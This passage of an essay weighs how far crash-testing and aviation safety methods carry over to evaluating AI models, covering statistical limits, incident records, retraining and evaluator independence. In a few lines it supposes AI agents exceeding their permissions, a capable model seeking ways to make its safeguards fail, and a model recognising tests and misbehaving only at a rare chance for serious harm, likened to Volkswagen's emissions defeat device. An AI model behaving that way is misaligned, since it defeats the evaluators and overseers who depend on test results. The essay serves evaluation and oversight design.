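Kahane could check crash-test scores because there were failures to count. Suppose that one driver dies in each fatal head-on collision between two similar cars, and that the risk is 20% lower in the safer car. Drivers of the safer cars will then account for 0.8/1.8, or 44%, of the deaths instead of 50%. Distinguishing 44% from 50% with 95% confidence takes about 310 collisions. An energy supplier whose chatbot gets 1% of 100,000 monthly conversations wrong has 1,000 errors a month to compare with its test results. Someone predicting an AI catastrophe has no past catastrophes to compare with the prediction, and waiting for 310 of them would be unacceptable.

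Defenders of the analogy can reply that these conditions did not exist from the start. The US government had to pay for the record of every fatal road crash that it has kept since 1975. Kahane's results came about 15 years after the first ratings, once enough of the tested cars had collided. On this argument, governments should pay for incident records as well as tests. Records of AI agents exceeding their permissions could help researchers check whether scores on obedience tests predict how agents behave in use.

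Aircraft engineers estimated the risk of rare failures by combining the measured failure rates of parts, rather than waiting to observe a billion hours of flight. AI developers could do the same with a model and its safeguards. But unlike an aircraft part, a capable model might search for ways to make the safeguards fail.

Changes to the product weaken the comparison for everyday uses too. The 737 MAX was derived from a design certified in 1967, and regulators required new checks only on the parts that had changed or were affected by the changes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this approach worked for separate changes but not for their combined effects. Retraining can alter a model's behaviour on tasks the developer never meant to change, so it is even harder to tell which earlier test results still apply. A hospital can partly solve this by insisting on a fixed version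 of the model.

Some cars have also behaved differently during tests. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring cars' emissions in traffic, and the EU later added road tests to its approval rules.

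AI testers can copy that method for ordinary work by comparing test results with a sample of real conversations. The method is less useful for a model that would misbehave only when it had a rare chance to do serious harm, because a sample of normal use might not include such a chance. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote their software deliberately, so investigators could look for it in the code, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

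Crash testers generally buy cars from dealers, so a manufacturer cannot give them a specially prepared one. AI evaluators could often get the same protection by testing a chatbot through an ordinary customer account. Evaluators would still need the developer's help to test for hazards with the safeguards off, just as crash testers would need the manufacturer's help to test a car that was not yet on sale.

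The analogy gives the least guidance on deliberate misuse. The one-in-a-billion target covers failures of the aircraft, not hijackings. Airports and governments guard against hijackers with passenger searches, locked cockpit doors and intelligence work, because an attacker chooses the weakest point and past failure rates do not predict that choice. A government that borrowed aviation's methods for AI would need the same division of work, with reliability engineers estimating how often an agent fails by accident and security specialists investigating what an attacker could make it do.
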